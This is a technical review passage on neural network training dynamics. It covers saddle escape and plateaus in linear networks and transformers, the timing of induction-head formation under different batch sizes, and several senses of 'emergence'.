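*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) cites earlier proofs that gradient descent without noise can take exponential time to pass a long series of saddles, and that suitable noise prevents this.

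### Deep linear networks

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, studied a case where theorists can follow the whole process. Let $a$ be the strength of a pattern in the data and $s$ its strength in the network. With two weight matrices of equal size and no noise,

$$\dot s = 2(a-s)\,s.$$

The state $s=0$ is a saddle, from which $s$ grows at rate $2a$ until it levels off at $a$. For the three pattern strengths in their standard experiment, the equation gives:

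| Pattern strength $a$ | Half learned, from $s=0.001$ | Half learned, from $s=0.000001$ | Time from 10% to 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 4.7 | 9.6 | 3.1 |
| 0.4 | 7.5 | 16.1 | 5.5 |

With smaller starting weights, the network starts learning each pattern later but learns it just as quickly once it starts, so the patterns are spread further apart in time. The network learns the strongest pattern, passes close to another saddle where it hasn't yet learned the weaker ones, and then leaves that saddle too. This process, called saddle-to-saddle dynamics, gives the loss curve a staircase shape.

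Extra layers lengthen the wait. With $D$ weight matrices the equation becomes $\dot s = D(a-s)\,s^{2-2/D}$, so for $D>2$ the relative growth rate shrinks as $s$ approaches zero. If $s$ starts at one millionth and $a=1$, the wait is about 100 time units for three matrices and 500 for four. According to *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, these logarithmic and power-law waits persist in networks with smooth nonlinear functions, but only the layers that suppress the signal count towards the depth.

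Weight decay can trap a network on such a plateau, as it does in Ersoy and Wiesner's three-layer networks. A flat loss alone doesn't show whether a network is trapped or slowly leaving a saddle.

As in the single-feature model, SGD noise vanishes when the weights are zero, so it can do little to start the growth. In a two-matrix network without label errors, the noise is strongest when the network has half learned the pattern. Corlouer and colleagues' reduced equation contains an average push from the noise that stays positive at $s=0$, but this conflicts with their covariance formula, which gives no noise there.

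In their experiments, which used a learning rate of 0.005 and a batch size of one by default, SGD learned the patterns in the same order as gradient descent, but more slowly. Noise therefore lengthened the plateaus. It would have shortened them if the network had been waiting to cross a barrier. The size of the slowdown is unexplained. For a single input, a direct calculation gives a slowdown of only $\eta a/B$, or 0.5% at these settings. In one comparison, SGD took 200 units of time to learn all the patterns, while a continuous model with the same noise covariance took 30.

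### Plateaus in transformers

Gopalani and Hu trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list of 16, modulo 17. They drew 256 new examples at every step and used no weight decay. The network soon learned to give the first answer, which is a copy of the first number, but its loss then stayed nearly flat before dropping sharply.

The network was improving during the plateau. Attention is the mechanism that selects which inputs the network uses, and Gopalani and Hu measured the share of it that went to the right positions. This share rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely fell. Multiplying the attention at the right positions by 10 shortened the plateau, and multiplying by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. Starting with fully trained attention weights removed most of the plateau, but starting with fully trained weights in the later layers did not.

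*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) explains why attention is slow to learn. In the paper's simplest task, a sequence has $m$ items, each a list of $d$ numbers, and the answer depends only on the last item. At first the model spreads its attention evenly, so the last item gets a share of $1/m$ and the other weights receive little useful signal. Until those weights improve, attending more to the last item helps little. As attention and the other weights improve, each speeds up the other's learning, as the layers of a linear network do, and together they grow at a rate of about $1/(m\sqrt d)$.

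In simulations of this simplified model, plateau length was proportional to $m^{0.99}d^{0.49}$, close to the theory. Plateau length in two-layer transformers trained with Adam also followed a power law, with exponents of 0.80 and 1.29. In a harder task, where the transformer had to find a symbol among earlier pairs and give its partner, doubling the number of pairs made the plateau almost five times as long. Power laws are more consistent with growth from a saddle than with escape over a barrier whose height is proportional to sequence length, because the escape time would grow exponentially with that length. However, none of these fits tests the effect of noise.

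Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained transformers on a task with 16 outputs, each of which depends on three of 16 input bits. The loss fell in steps, with each drop occurring when the transformer learned where to attend for one output. The order in which the outputs were learned differed between seeds, unlike in linear networks, where the strength of the patterns determines the order. All the outputs in this task are equally hard, so small differences between runs can determine which is learned first.

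In a second task, transformers made no progress in 10,000 steps when each state had 512 cells. Adding a bias towards the right cells cut the plateau to about 100 steps at every length tested. These interventions show what the network is slow to learn, but they would also shorten the plateau if a barrier caused it.

### A batch-size test

Induction heads are parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns: if B followed A earlier in the text, they predict B after the next A. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured when they form in models that read a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text once. They varied the batch size from 4 to 512 passages and the passage length $C$ from 4 to 2,048 tokens. The number of steps before the heads formed was approximately

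$$\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

For passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 4,700 steps at $B=4$ and 780 at $B=512$. Doubling the batch size therefore reduces the number of steps by 23%, which none of the simplest explanations predicts:

| Explanation | Steps needed after doubling the batch size |
|---|---|
| Threshold in the amount of data seen | Half as many |
| Growth from a saddle without noise | The same number |
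| Activated escape | Far more |
| Measured | 23% fewer |

The result is strong evidence against activated escape if the learning rate stayed the same. It also counts against a fixed data threshold, because the models with the largest batches had trained on about 20 times as much text by the time the heads formed.

Growth from a saddle could explain the result if the optimiser was Adam or a close variant, as is usual for language models. When noise dominates the gradient, Adam's rescaling makes the useful part of each step grow in proportion to the square root of the batch size, so doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps needed by 29%. When noise is negligible, batch size should have no effect. Consistent with this, Aoyama and colleagues found that the heads' timing changed less beyond a batch size of 128.

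Induction heads also formed earlier with longer passages, whereas Zucchet and colleagues and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that longer contexts delay them. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that in natural text, a longer passage provides more tokens and repetitions per step, which outweighs the added difficulty of finding the right token.

### A transition in a small language model

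*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports a sudden change that the loss curve does not show. Hong and Hong trained a model with 3.6 million weights to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, using five seeds. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. Between about epochs 230 and 250, several measures changed together, while the training and validation losses fell smoothly. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters.

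Hong and Hong's main evidence comes from counting the correct words in each window of 21 words and dividing the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio equals 1 for rare, independent events. It fell from near 1 to well below 1 for correct words, and rose towards 1 for incorrect words. They take this as a sign that the model had begun to use words in a more regular way.

However, the same reversal would occur if the words were independent throughout. If each word is correct with probability $p$, the ratio is $1-p$ for correct words and $p$ for incorrect ones. As $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1, while the ratio for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The experiment shows that the model learned to spell words over a fairly short period, but most of the statistics add little beyond the share of correct words.

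But an internal measure can change sharply while the loss falls smoothly. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear model with unlimited data in which each step shrinks the random starting weights and strengthens the signal. At a critical time, one signal-carrying direction separates from the random ones. With a square weight matrix, starting variance 1 and $\eta=0.01$, this happens after about 69 steps, when the loss has fallen to a quarter of its initial value. The transition is sharp in a very large matrix, but it involves no plateau, barrier or noise.

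### Three meanings of emergence

Researchers use "emergence" to describe jumps during a single training run, jumps between smaller and larger models, and jumps that come from the choice of metric. Only the first kind directly concerns training dynamics.

A metric can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right. If the accuracy per token rises from 70% to 90% and then 99%, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 35% and then 90%. Schaeffer and colleagues, cited by Baherwani and colleagues, argue that all-or-nothing metrics like this one explain many reported cases of emergence.

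Baherwani and colleagues therefore also tracked the probability that language models assigned to the right next token. It too rose abruptly, between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. This rules out an all-or-nothing score as the cause, but a probability can also make a gradual change look abrupt, because it is an S-shaped function of the gap between the model's scores for the right token and the alternatives. Steady growth in that gap produces a plateau followed by a fairly quick rise.

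A jump in ability between model sizes can come from differences in timing. If larger models learn a skill sooner and all models train for the same number of steps, the smallest will seem to lack the skill, even though they might learn it with more training. Zucchet and colleagues add that many reports plot a skill against total computation, which combines model size and training length, so readers cannot tell which of the two caused the jump.

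### Why seeds learn at different times

Baherwani and colleagues compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 14 million to 410 million weights. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models with 160 million weights or more had learned it by the final step, 143,000, but some smaller ones had not. Larger models first gave the right answer earlier on average, though the step varied widely between seeds. The researchers recovered most of the improvement by copying the attention patterns of 16 attention heads from the first successful checkpoint into the previous one.

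Aoyama and colleagues found much less variation in when induction heads formed. The three seeds they trained at each of six settings agreed closely, but after the first 100 million tokens they saved checkpoints only every 100 million tokens, which limits how precisely they could time later transitions. They also found no significant effect of model size. Their results may differ partly because of how the transition was measured, since a model can attend to the right token before it ranks that token first.

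Variation between seeds is weak evidence for metastability because a saddle produces it too. If the starting distance $x_0$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation 0.001 and every seed has the same growth rate, the standard deviation of the waiting time is about 15% of its mean. Growth rates that differ between seeds would widen the spread. The Pythia comparison also does not separate the effects of the starting weights and other random differences between runs.

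A model that hasn't learned the skill after 143,000 steps may need more training, so its failure doesn't prove that it is behind a barrier. Baherwani and colleagues did not train the unsuccessful models for longer. The copying test for grokking networks would work here too, by training several copies of one stalled model on the data in different orders.
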